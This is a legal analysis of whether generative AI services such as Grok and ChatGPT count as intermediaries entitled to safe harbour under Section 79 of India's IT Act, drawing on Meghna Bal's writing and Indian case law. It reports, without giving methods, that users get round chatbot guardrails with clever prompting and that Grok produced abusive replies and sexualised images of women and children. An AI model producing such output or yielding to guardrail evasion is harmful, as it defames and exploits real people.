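# Meghna Bal on Safe Harbour and Intermediary Status for Generative AI under India's IT Act

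## How Indian law protects internet intermediaries

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives internet companies a "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what other people say through their services if they meet certain conditions. Parliament designed it for websites, search engines and network operators, and it is unclear how far it covers generative AI. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a shopkeeper in his town, and the chatbot falsely answers that she went to prison for fraud. He passes the answer on, and her customers leave. Liability could fall on the man who typed the question, the developer that built the model, or the deployer that offers it to the public in an app. Which of them has a defence depends a good deal on whether the law treats the chatbot's words as the firm's own or as somebody else's.

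Meghna Bal, an Indian lawyer, argues that a generative AI system fits neither of the law's two main roles, the publisher that answers for its own content and the intermediary that carries other people's. She argues that AI developers may warrant a safe harbour of their own. Bal directs the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, and advises Koan, a policy consultancy. She previously worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company and, before that, set up and led the India office of the blockchain firm Consensys, according to *Meghna Bal*, a profile by the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum. Earlier still, she was a junior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, according to New America's *Meghna Bal*.

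Bal has written little on this question. Her two main articles appeared a day apart in April 2025, after Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X, caused a row in India with its replies about politicians. They are *Grok* (2025), on the site BasisPoint Insight, and *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, in the news outlet ThePrint, which discloses the Koan role under the article. She also commented to the press in March 2025, with some of the comments carried by DESIblitz, and wrote a March 2024 article on a government AI advisory, which appears in ThePrint's *Posts by Meghna Bal*. Neither April article goes through Section 79 clause by clause.

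### Who counts as an intermediary

In December 2004 someone listed a CD with an indecent video for sale on the auction site bazee.com. Police arrested the seller and the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj, and the two faced identical charges, although a third party had uploaded the video. ICRIER, an economic research institute in New Delhi, lists the case in its timeline of Indian internet regulation as the one that exposed the gap in the law. The IT Act's safe harbour at the time protected a "network service provider" only from liability under the Act itself, and only if the provider could prove ignorance or due diligence.

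Parliament rewrote both the definition of an intermediary and the immunity through *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008*, which the Ministry of Law and Justice published in the official Gazette in February 2009. Under the present Section 2(1)(w), an intermediary, "with respect to any particular electronic records", is a person who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of someone else, or who "provides any service with respect to that record". The definition lists examples such as telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, cyber cafes and online auction sites like Bajaj's. The word "includes" introduces the list, so a service missing from it can still qualify.

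Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, take the words "any particular" to mean that a company is an intermediary only for a given record, because of what it does with that record. On this reading, a newspaper's website is an intermediary for readers' comments and a publisher of its articles. Courts have allowed firms to do a good deal while remaining intermediaries. In *Amazon v. Amway*, which Rajkotwala and Ghopesh discuss, the Delhi High Court accepted warehousing, packaging and logistics as compatible with intermediary status, though those services still related to third parties' product listings.

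### The immunity and its conditions

Section 79(1) exempts intermediaries, in certain cases, from liability for third-party information, data or links that they host or make available. The exemption applies despite any other law in force, which was the main change from the older version. A firm can now raise Section 79 against a criminal defamation charge or a civil suit for damages, for example.

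The definition of "information" in the Income Tax Department's copy of the Act is broad, covering text, images, sound, voice and computer programmes. An Explanation at the end of Section 79 defines "third party information" as any information that an intermediary deals with in its capacity as an intermediary. This definition seems circular and does not mention authorship. Authorship becomes relevant through Section 2(1)(w), because a firm that acts on behalf of another person is handling that person's record. Together, the two provisions exclude a company's own statements from the immunity.

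Section 79(2) sets the conditions in three clauses, which are easy to misread because there is only one conjunction between them. Clause (a) covers a firm whose function is limited to giving access to a communication system over which other people's information travels or is temporarily stored, such as a broadband provider. The word "or" separates it from clause (b), which covers a firm that does not initiate the transmission, does not select who receives it, and does not select or modify what it contains. Clause (c) follows a semicolon with no conjunction, and requires the intermediary to observe due diligence and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes.

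To keep its immunity, a firm must meet clause (c), which requires due diligence, and either clause (a) or clause (b). If clause (c) were just another alternative, a firm that exercised due diligence could rewrite its users' posts and still be immune, which would leave clause (b) with no purpose. The government also treats due diligence as compulsory for everyone.

Even then, the firm loses the immunity under Section 79(3) if it "conspired or abetted or aided or induced" the unlawful act. It also loses the immunity if it receives actual knowledge, or a government notice, that someone is using material on its systems to commit an unlawful act, and fails to remove or disable that material expeditiously and without spoiling the evidence.

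### What "actual knowledge" means

Under the 2011 rules, a written complaint from an affected person obliged a platform to act within 36 hours. The Supreme Court narrowed this duty in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), holding that "actual knowledge" in Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act means knowledge of a court order directing removal. The judges reasoned that firms such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests, and that it would be very difficult for a private company to decide which were legitimate.

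After *Shreya Singhal*, a government notice can still trigger an intermediary's duty to remove content. But the court limited both court orders and government notices to the subjects in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, the closed list of grounds on which the state may restrict speech. Bal's analysis in ThePrint also starts from these grounds. She counts eight, including defamation and public order, and adds that a competent court must decide whether a given piece of speech falls under one of them.

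Platforms can rely on *Shreya Singhal* with more confidence against private complaints than against government notices. X Corp argued before the Karnataka High Court that Section 79(3)(b) only marks the point where immunity ends and gives officials no power to order content removed. A single judge rejected the challenge in September 2025 and held that *Shreya Singhal*, a ruling on the 2011 rules, could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. The next month, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), tightened the government's own procedure. Since 15 November 2025, a notice has had to come from a senior officer and give reasons. The aim, according to the government portal Digital India, is removal in a "transparent, proportionate and accountable manner".

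### Due diligence, and what happens without it

*The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (the IT Rules), issued by MeitY, set out what due diligence requires. Under Rule 3(1)(b), an intermediary must tell users its rules, privacy policy and user agreement, in English or in an Indian language of the user's choice. It must also make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting certain kinds of content, including obscene material, content harmful to children, copyright infringement, impersonation and anything that violates a law in force.

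An October 2022 amendment changed this rule in two ways. Intermediaries previously only had to inform users of what they must not post, but now they must also make efforts to prevent such posts. Because the rule requires only efforts, a single prohibited post does not by itself put an intermediary in breach. The amendment also removed the words "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list, because MeitY wanted courts to decide what is defamatory. The rule now covers defamation only as a violation of some other law.

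Under Rule 7, if an intermediary fails to observe the rules, Section 79(1) "shall not be applicable to such intermediary", and it becomes liable for punishment under any law in force, including the penal code. The government repeated this to Parliament in August 2026, as IANS (2026) reported in *Govt: Internet Must Stay Free of Obscene Content, Deepfakes*. The wording leaves unclear how much immunity an intermediary loses for one lapse. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, takes the broad view that every meme, video and article on the platform then becomes the intermediary's legal problem, "if a case is filed". The narrower view, that the intermediary loses protection only for the content its lapse concerned, fits better with the definition of an intermediary, which applies record by record.

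The qualification about a case being filed matters on either view because Section 79 provides a defence and creates no offence. A firm that loses this defence is in the same position as any other defendant, and the complainant must still prove every element of the wrong. Rule 7 seems harsher at first, but a firm is "liable for punishment under any law" only if it has broken one.

The Supreme Court interpreted the earlier version of Section 79 in *Google India v. Visaka Industries* (2019). Visaka, a maker of asbestos cement products, had brought a criminal defamation complaint over posts that an anti-asbestos campaigner put on Google Groups in 2008, before the present section was in force. The court held that the earlier version did not protect Google against the law of defamation. It let the case go to trial, where Visaka would have to show, among other things, that Google had published the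 posts.

### A defamatory post, from start to finish

Take a dentist in Pune and a former patient who writes on a social network that she reuses needles. The claim is false.

The network stores and transmits the post on the patient's behalf, so it is an intermediary for that post. The statutory list does not name social networks, but Indian regulation has long treated them as intermediaries, as Mohan and Devadasan (2023) describe in *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India*. The post is third-party information because the patient wrote it. If the network's staff had written a "trending in Pune" item that repeated the claim, that would be the network's own content and Section 79 would not cover it.

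A social network does far more than give access to a communication system, so it cannot use clause (a) of Section 79(2) and must rely on clause (b). The patient initiated the transmission by pressing the button. Nobody at the network edited his words, and the Delhi High Court held in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) that automatic reformatting does not count as modification.

Whether the network selects the receiver is harder to settle. If the post reaches only people who follow the patient, he and his followers made that choice. If a recommendation system shows it to forty thousand strangers, the dentist's lawyer can argue that the network chose them. In November 2026 the government was considering changes that could make platforms liable for algorithm-driven content, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Two days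 after that report, the digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) issued a statement on news that MeitY had begun discussing whether to reconsider the Section 79 protection.

The dentist's lawyer will next ask about due diligence, including whether the network published its rules, whether it reminded users of them, and whether a grievance officer answers complaints. The network must now send those reminders at least every three months, according to SCC Online's (2026) summary of the February 2026 amendment. Suppose the network did all this and did nothing to encourage the patient, so it was not complicit either.

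The dentist complains to the grievance officer. The network has to deal with her complaint, because ignoring it would be a failure of due diligence, but it may leave the post up, since under *Shreya Singhal* her letter does not give it actual knowledge. She then wins a court order for removal, and the network has three hours to take the post down. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes this deadline, which also dates from February 2026. If the demand had instead come as a government takedown notice, the network would also be expected to show it to the patient, following a MeitY advisory that Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December.

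If the network meets the deadline, it keeps its immunity and the dentist cannot recover damages from it for the post. If it waits a week, it loses Section 79's protection and she can sue it alongside the patient. She still has to prove her case, and the network can deny that it published the statement or raise any other defence available in defamation law. It may also have to answer to the court for ignoring the order. The dentist could sue the patient from the first day, because Section 79 protects intermediaries and he is the author.

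## Whether a generative AI service is an intermediary

In March 2025, users of X were asking Grok about Indian politicians, and some of its rude replies drew MeitY's attention. Grok could also swear in Indian languages, including Hindi typed in Latin letters. An official said the ministry wanted to understand why, Aditi Agrawal reported in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (2025). MeitY had not sent X a formal notice, but its officials were trying to work out whether liability for such a reply lies with the user who typed the prompt, the company that made the model, or the platform that hosts it.

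Asked whether X could be responsible for Grok's output, a government source told the news agency PTI, "Prima facie, it seems Yes," according to Rediff Money's *X Responsible for Grok AI Content* (2025). The source called this a personal view that still needed legal scrutiny, so the headline was much firmer than the remark.

MeitY had faced a similar question a year earlier, when Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A junior minister cited Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules but, as Tech Policy Press noted, did not specify how Google had broken it. The omission matters because Rule 3(1)(b) concerns what an intermediary's users post, so applying it to Gemini's answer assumes that Google is an intermediary for what Gemini writes.

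Bal notes in ThePrint, in response to the Grok row, that the Supreme Court had ruled the month before that the government need not restrict speech merely because it might offend the majority. A rude answer about a politician is therefore not unlawful in itself. The question of liability arises when an answer breaks a law, for example by falsely accusing someone of a crime.

### Bal's comparison of control

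Bal compares online services by how much control they have over content. In her BasisPoint Insight article, she writes that publishers have "almost complete control over their output", while intermediaries have limited ability to control their users' posts in advance. She places generative AI systems between the two, with a "moderate" ability to control content. She notes that developers already build in guardrails, and that ChatGPT, for instance, would not recreate images of celebrities when she was writing. But users can often get around these guardrails with clever prompting.

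Bal also argues that the user and the system make the output together. Grok, for example, seemed to match the user's tone, in her words "slur for slur". A polite question tended to get a polite answer, so a person who received an abusive reply had often helped to produce it. Bal writes in ThePrint that older safe harbour laws required intermediaries to have almost no involvement in creating content. A chatbot firm cannot claim this, but it also differs from a newspaper, whose readers do not help to write its articles.

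Control and authorship usually go together. A social network, for example, does not write its users' posts and cannot check them all beforehand. A chatbot is different because the firm's model produces every word of the answer, although nobody at the firm can predict what those words will be. Section 79 of the IT Act is mostly about the firm's role in the content rather than whether the firm could have foreseen it. Bal's comparison of control therefore works better as an argument about what the law should be than as a reading of the present text.

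Bal says it is a "gray area" in India whether platforms hosting AI tools are liable for the answers those tools give, because the user and the AI share in creating the content. She does not assert that generative AI services are intermediaries, and she does not present her view as a reading of the Act's text. She mentions a case in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and infers that platforms might be liable whether a human or a machine wrote the answer. The case is a limited guide to Indian law, since the airline was informing its own customer about its own service, not carrying a third party's words as a platform does. Bal leaves it to regulators to decide how far to treat systems like Grok as publishers, and whether to set up a system of due diligence for them instead.

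### A chatbot's answer under Section 79

If the shopkeeper sues the firm whose chatbot falsely said she had gone to prison for fraud, the firm has to show that it was an intermediary for the record she complains about. It could easily show this for the prompt, which the user wrote and the firm only received. But she is complaining about the answer, which did not exist until the model generated it.

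The firm's best reply is probably that the user is the author and the model is his instrument, like a word processor. xAI has defended Grok in roughly this way. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh find some support for the argument in the IT Act's attribution rules. Under Section 11, a message that a system sends automatically may be attributed to whoever offers the system. But the Act follows a United Nations model law, and the official guide to that law limits such attribution to messages with no direct human involvement. A chatbot answers when a person prompts it. If that makes the user the originator of the answer, the answer is third-party information and Section 79 can cover it.

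How convincing this is depends on what the user typed. If he wrote "draft a post saying that the shopkeeper went to prison for fraud", the accusation is his and the model only supplied the phrasing. If he asked who owns the corner shop and the model added the accusation, it is strange to say that the firm was carrying it on his behalf. As Akshat Agrawal (2025), a litigator, argues in *Unpacking MeitY's Proposed IT Rules Amendments*, the input and the output are distinct records. The model builds the output from patterns in training data that the developer curated.

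The Act's definition of an "originator" does not settle whether the firm is an intermediary, because it excludes intermediaries and a court would have to decide that question before applying it. The definition covers both a person who generates an electronic message and a person who causes one to be generated, so the firm and the user could both be originators of the same answer. This fits Bal's account of shared creation, but it does not help the firm, because Section 79 makes no provision for someone who is partly the author.

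If the firm gets past this stage, it must still satisfy clause (b) of Section 79(2), because it cannot claim that it only gives access to a communication system. In a private chat, the user arguably initiates the transmission and is also its receiver, which would satisfy two of the clause's three requirements. The third is that the firm must not "select or modify the information contained in the transmission". AI-generated content is unlikely to meet this requirement, according to the India chapter of a practice guide by Chambers, a publisher of legal directories.

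The firm could cite *MySpace*, where the Delhi High Court did not count automatic reformatting as modification. But reformatting a video leaves its content the same, whereas the chatbot added an accusation. The firm could also argue that it modified nothing, because no earlier version of the answer existed. That argument would hurt its case, because without an earlier version there was no third party's information for the firm to carry.

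Akshat Agrawal also sets out a case for the developer. He describes generative models as self-evolving because they keep learning from users after release in ways the developer does not direct, which leaves the developer without editorial control in the ordinary sense. This description is doubtful for most chatbots, since conversations do not normally change the model while it is in use, and the developer decides whether to train a later version on them. His point about editorial control still holds, because developers cannot foresee individual answers even from a model that never changes. But that is again an argument about foresight, and clause (b) makes no exception for modifications that nobody foresaw.

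### AI services attached to someone else's post

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think some AI services can qualify as intermediaries and others cannot, depending on what the AI is working on. They rely on the second half of the definition in Section 2(1)(w), which covers anyone who provides "any service with respect to that record". The word "any" is broad. In *Snapdeal v. GoDaddy*, for example, the Delhi High Court accepted that a domain name registrar could act as a broker for names and suggest alternatives. They read the narrower words "that record" as requiring a record that exists independently of the service.

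Rajkotwala and Ghopesh's main example is Grok on X. A user can tag Grok under someone's post and ask it to explain or check the post. X has already received, stored and transmitted that post for its author. Grok's reply doesn't change the post and responds to a user's instruction, so they think it could count as a service with respect to the post. They say the same of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, when it answers questions about a product listing.

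On this view, a standalone chatbot fits the definition poorly. A prompt is an electronic record, but it only triggers the answer, and nobody is asking the firm to send it to anyone else. If a prompt were enough, any system that processes user input could claim to be an intermediary. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh also accept that a tagged reply starts to look like the platform's own publication if it contains an invented defamatory claim that can't be traced to the post or the user's instruction.

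This exception removes much of the protection, because a person who sues over a Grok reply will usually be suing over something Grok added. If Grok only repeated the post, whoever wrote the post is the more obvious defendant. Being an intermediary also does not guarantee immunity. X could argue that it did not modify "the information contained in the transmission", because the original post is untouched. The complainant would answer that the relevant transmission is the reply, and that Grok composed all of it. The complainant seems to have the stronger argument, since the immunity only matters for the text that someone is suing over.

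Still, their approach follows the wording of the Act more closely than a rule that all AI services are intermediaries or that none are. It also explains why one product can be treated differently depending on where people use it. For example, Grok might be part of an intermediary service when someone tags it under a post but fall outside the definition when someone opens it as a separate app.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

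Bal also asks in ThePrint whether Grok is part of X's intermediary service and, if so, whether it must refuse queries that conflict with the IT Rules or X's own guidelines. X deploys Grok, which comes from xAI, a company she describes as X's parent. She then asks whether the liability rules would differ for Perplexity, an AI search service from an unrelated company that is also available on X. She does not answer these questions.

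DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects*, a response to the January 2026 dispute over sexualised images made with Grok, distinguishes AI tools that a platform hosts from AI that the platform builds and integrates itself. It argues that the outside company behind a hosted tool is directly liable as the originator, because it controls the training and operation, while the platform keeps its safe harbour on the usual conditions. When the AI is the platform's own, the platform may become a publisher or originator, because it chose the training data, the model design and the guardrails.

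In Bal's example, this would protect X from liability for Perplexity's answers but probably not for Grok's. The result for Perplexity seems right, because if Perplexity replies through an account on X, it is in much the same position as the patient who posted about the dentist, and X stores and transmits the reply on its behalf.

This split makes Grok look easier to classify than it is. xAI and X could be separate companies in law, and Section 2(1)(w) only requires that an intermediary act for "another person". X could therefore argue that it hosts xAI's output just as it hosts Perplexity's. A court might well reject this argument if X decides where Grok appears and what instructions it runs on, but it would do so because X controls the service. Common ownership would only be evidence of that control. Ownership also does not always matter in Indian regulation. The same article notes that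 the securities regulator, SEBI, makes the firms it supervises solely responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them.

The Delhi High Court has already considered a company that runs both an intermediary service and another business. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), a removals company, Agarwal Packers and Movers, complained that people who searched for its name on Google saw advertisements for its rivals. Google let advertisers bid on keywords, including other firms' trademarks, and offered a tool that suggested effective keywords. Its software ranked the advertisements by bid size and estimated quality.

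Google claimed safe harbour because the advertisers were third parties. The judges rejected this claim, describing Google as an "active participant" that selected who would see the infringing links. They said Google had "pervasive control" over its advertising business and did not gain immunity merely because that business was "dovetailed with its service as an intermediary". WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the full judgment.

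Akshat Agrawal argues that if Google could lose safe harbour for ranking advertisements that other people wrote, a generative AI firm, whose model writes new text, should lose it more easily. The analogy is limited because Google was in effect selling the use of the trademarks, and had changed its policy to allow this, whereas a chatbot firm does not sell false statements about shopkeepers. The judges also stressed that their views were provisional (prima facie) and that Google would lose the immunity only if its activities turned out to be infringing. The ruling is more useful on the narrower point that X's status as an intermediary for posts does not automatically extend to Grok.

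Whether Grok must refuse what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits depends on the same point. If Grok is part of X's intermediary service, refusing some prompts would be an obvious way to make the reasonable efforts that the rule requires. If it is not, the rule does not apply to Grok, and X would have neither due diligence obligations nor immunity for Grok's answers.

Since February 2026, Rule 3(3) has required an intermediary that offers a tool for making "synthetically generated information" to take measures against unlawful output. That term covers only audio and visual material, so the rule does not apply to the written replies that started the dispute in 2025.

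Rule 3(3) does not settle who is an intermediary either. It applies where "an intermediary offers" such a tool, and Rajkotwala and Ghopesh see two ways to read this. A company that is an intermediary for some of its activities might count as one for its AI tools too, or each tool might have to meet the Act's definition separately. They prefer the second reading, because MeitY made the rule under powers that the Act gives it and cannot use them to widen the Act's definition. A court could strike down the rule to the extent that it widens that definition. Akshat Agrawal made the same objection to the draft in October 2025. He argued that Amazon's status as an intermediary for its marketplace does not show that it is one for Rufus. He considers the status of Rufus unclear, while Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think it can qualify.

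### What the government and the Calcutta High Court have said

The government's own advisers have doubted whether the definition fits. A committee that MeitY set up in July 2025 recommended clarifying how the IT Act classifies AI systems, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary. The summary calls it "questionable" whether the definition of an intermediary covers models that generate data from prompts. The committee's report, the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), says that India does not need a separate AI law for now, but that the rules for classifying digital platforms should be updated to describe the functions and liability of different actors in the AI value chain.

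Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, whether generative AI systems such as chatbots are intermediaries. He also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to separate systems that give access to third-party content from those that generate content independently. On 29 July 2026, Jitin Prasada, a minister of state at MeitY, replied in general terms. He wrote that both intermediary status and the Section 79 exemption depend on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, as quoted in ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

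This reply rules out treating all generative AI services as intermediaries, or none of them, and is compatible with deciding function by function. But Prasada did not say which functions count, which was the point of Tewari's question. On separate guidelines, he said only that the government was consulting stakeholders and would follow the usual legislative process if it needed new law, Outlook India reported. A minister's reply does not bind the courts.

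The courts may get few chances to decide the question in disputes with the government. A platform that denied being an intermediary would give up its safe harbour, and the government would undermine its own rules by denying that the platform was one. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh therefore expect the challenge to come from private parties who want to defeat the immunity.

IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court in December 2025 because ChatGPT left out links to its listings, even when users asked for products from IndiaMART. OpenAI said it withheld the links because IndiaMART was on a United States government list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that ChatGPT still showed links to other sites on the same list, and asked for an interim order requiring OpenAI to include links to its listings.

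The court refused on 20 May 2026, mainly because IndiaMART had no legal right to appear on another company's platform, as JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) explains. The court also noted that IndiaMART had itself blocked ChatGPT from crawling its website.

The court took the prima facie view that ChatGPT is an originator. It reasoned that a search engine works like a directory that points to other people's websites, whereas a large language model generates new content in response to a query. The court called ChatGPT "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary", but expressly left the final decision for trial, where it could hear technical and expert evidence. Despite the title of its note, JSA warns readers to treat the order as an early signal and not as a definitive statement of law.

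The finding carries less weight than the title suggests for other reasons too. IndiaMART had no right to the links, so it would have lost whether or not OpenAI was an intermediary. The dispute was also about links to other websites, the part of ChatGPT that most resembles a search engine, and the IT Act names search engines as intermediaries. The court characterised ChatGPT as a whole, although the Act's definition applies record by record. Its reasoning is more persuasive for a case like the shopkeeper's, where the model wrote the offending sentence itself.

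The court also called on Parliament to create a distinct form of liability for AI platforms, divided between developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation over the system". This is close to Bal's account of moderate control and shared creation, but the court was recommending a new law, so the proposal gave OpenAI no immunity under the current one.

IndiaMART appealed, but the parties then settled out of court. On 17 November 2026, two judges dismissed the appeal as "not pressed" without discussing whether ChatGPT is an intermediary, in Justice Basak's (2026) order in *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*. The court had left that question open until it could hear technical evidence, and the settlement makes it unlikely that it ever will.

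## What an AI provider gains or loses with safe harbour

Safe harbour is useful to a firm only once somebody has a claim against it, and Bal starts with two earlier questions. In remarks DESIblitz published in 2025, she said one must first ask whether the speech falls within the restrictions the Constitution permits, and then "unbundle where, and how, it crosses the line under different laws".

The first question is easy to answer for the shopkeeper whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, because defamation is one of the grounds in Article 19(2). The second takes more work to answer. She could sue for damages under civil defamation law, which Indian courts have developed case by case, or bring a criminal complaint under Section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the penal code in force since July 2024. Criminal defamation requires that whoever made or published the accusation intended to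 harm her reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that it would. A civil claim generally does not require this.

Bal also writes in ThePrint that context and intent matter. She considers it lawful for an author to ask a chatbot for examples of hate speech for a history book, and distinguishes this from using a chatbot to stir up violence in public.

If a court decides the constitutional question, as Bal says it must, the same judge would rule on the firm's immunity in the shopkeeper's suit. The firm would probably raise Section 79 early, because it could end the case without any finding on the accusation. Bal's sequence fits government notices less well, because an official can demand removal before any court has looked at the content, and a firm that waits for a judgment puts its immunity at risk.

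### The shopkeeper's case without immunity

If the court decides that the answer was the provider's own content, the shopkeeper must then prove that the words were about her, that they would damage her reputation, and that the provider published them. In defamation law, telling one other person counts as publishing, and the man who typed the question is that person, so the privacy of the chat does not help the provider much. The provider could still argue that the man was the real publisher, at least if his prompt contained the accusation.

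The provider cannot rely on the defence of truth, because the accusation is false. It might point to an on-screen warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and a judge could accept that the warning makes readers more sceptical. But the shopkeeper never agreed to the warning, and her customers never saw it because they heard the story from the man.

The parties would also dispute the amount of damages. Most of her loss came after the man repeated the story, and she can sue him too, so the court would have to decide how much of the loss the provider is liable for.

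A criminal complaint would be harder to prove, since nobody at the firm knew what the chatbot had said about the woman. That could change if she wrote to the firm and the chatbot kept repeating the accusation, because the firm would then have reason to believe the accusation was harming her.

A provider without immunity may still win, but it loses a way to end the case early. The Supreme Court sent *Visaka* to trial eleven years after the posts appeared. For a small developer, a dispute of that length could cost more than the damages.

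### What the Air Canada tribunal decided

Bal's example of a company held responsible for its chatbot comes from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary fare and applied for the reduction within days, but could not get a refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

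In the small-claims ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

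The decision held the airline responsible, not the AI, and never uses the word "publisher". It therefore does not support DESIblitz's statement that courts in the case "treated the AI as a publisher", which is DESIblitz's own wording and not a quotation from Bal. DESIblitz also reports that Bal cited the case when asked whether Grok could face criminal liability, but a civil ruling about a refund is little help with that question.

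Indian courts can consider foreign rulings for their reasoning but do not have to follow them, and this one carries modest weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them. Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases, in a post to a mailing list on private law titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

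The reasoning in Moffatt would be most useful in India in cases with similar facts, such as a bank's chatbot quoting a customer the wrong loan rate. But the shopkeeper was not the firm's customer and did not rely on the answer, so she could not use Moffatt's legal ground. The ruling also concerns a deployer, and it neither identifies the chatbot's developer nor addresses any safe harbour.

### The same case with immunity

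Suppose the court accepts that the man was the author of the answer and the provider was an intermediary. If the provider met the conditions of Section 79, the shopkeeper cannot recover damages from the provider, even if the accusation was false. She can still sue the man, but he may have no money.

For a written answer, the provider must meet the same general conditions as the dentist's social network, including the three-hour removal deadline. Since February 2026 it has also had seven days to resolve an ordinary complaint, down from fifteen.

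Removal works less well for a chatbot than for a social network. Deleting a post removes that copy, but if a chatbot provider deletes the answer from the man's chat history, the model may still give the same answer to the next person who asks. The three-hour rule requires an intermediary to remove information or disable access to it, but doesn't make clear whether the provider must also stop the model from repeating the accusation. Retraining the model would take far longer than three hours. The provider might be able to add a filter in that time that blocks answers about the shopkeeper, but it would also block accurate ones.

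### Synthetic images, video and sound

The amendment that took effect on 20 February 2026 adds stricter duties for "synthetically generated information". MeitY defines this as audio, visual or audio-visual information created or altered artificially or algorithmically with a computer, so that it appears real. It must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

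The chatbot's written accusation falls outside this definition. A realistic picture of the shopkeeper in handcuffs would fall within it, but an obvious cartoon probably would not. The definition still does not cover synthetic text, although the minister, Jitin Prasada, included it when he described the threat from deepfakes to Parliament in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

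Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, is exempt if it does not materially change the meaning. Ordinary documents, presentations and training materials are also exempt unless they amount to false records. Translation and accessibility tools are exempt if they do not manipulate the underlying material.

Rule 3(3) requires the provider to take reasonable technical measures, such as automated filters, against unlawful synthetic content. MeitY lists several kinds of such content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who did not consent, false documents, and material that helps someone obtain explosives or weapons. The list also covers deceptive depictions of a real person's conduct. This would probably include the handcuffs picture, so the provider should try to block it and not merely label it.

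Other synthetic content must carry a label. The label on an image or video must be prominent, and audio must begin with an audible disclosure. The provider must also embed permanent metadata or a similar marker, as far as technically feasible, including a unique identifier that helps trace the content to the tool that made it. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

The final rule sets no minimum size for the label. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, says a label covering 10% of the display is already compulsory, but that figure comes from the October 2025 draft.

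A provider must also warn users that making unlawful synthetic content can lead to punishment, the loss of their account and, where the law allows, disclosure of their identity to the victim. Disclosure could matter to the shopkeeper if she does not know who made the picture. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. A network that knowingly permits or promotes unlabelled synthetic content in breach of the rules fails in its due diligence.

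The deadlines also favour people harmed by a picture over people harmed by text. An intermediary must act within two hours of a complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images, down from 24 hours, according to the summary of MeitY's guidance in Digital Policy Alert's *India*. If the handcuffs picture counts as a morphed image, the shopkeeper can have it removed without going to court, but her complaint alone does not oblige the provider to remove the written accusation.

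With the amendment, MeitY now states that removing content under the rules, including with automated tools, does not breach clause (b) of Section 79(2). This resolves a provider's worry that filtering might count as selecting or modifying content under that clause. The clarification covers only removal, so it doesn't address the objection that the model composed the content.

If a provider fails in these duties, Rule 7 applies and the shopkeeper's case proceeds as it would without immunity.

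Safe harbour is a poor bargain for an AI provider whose intermediary status is in doubt. The provider can pay for filters, labels and a complaints team, and a court may still decide that it was never an intermediary for the content and so had no immunity. It may comply anyway, because filters reduce the number of claims and ignoring the rules would risk a dispute with MeitY.

### MeitY's notice to X over Grok's images

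MeitY had already used the threat of removing safe harbour before the amendment took effect. Around the start of 2026, users were prompting Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, which then appeared on X. On 2 January MeitY sent a notice to X's chief compliance officer in India, accusing the company of failing in its due diligence.

MeitY told X to remove the unlawful images "without delay" while preserving the evidence, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*. It also wanted X to suspend or delete offending users' accounts and to review how Grok processed prompts, generated images and applied its guardrails. X had 72 hours to report what it had done.

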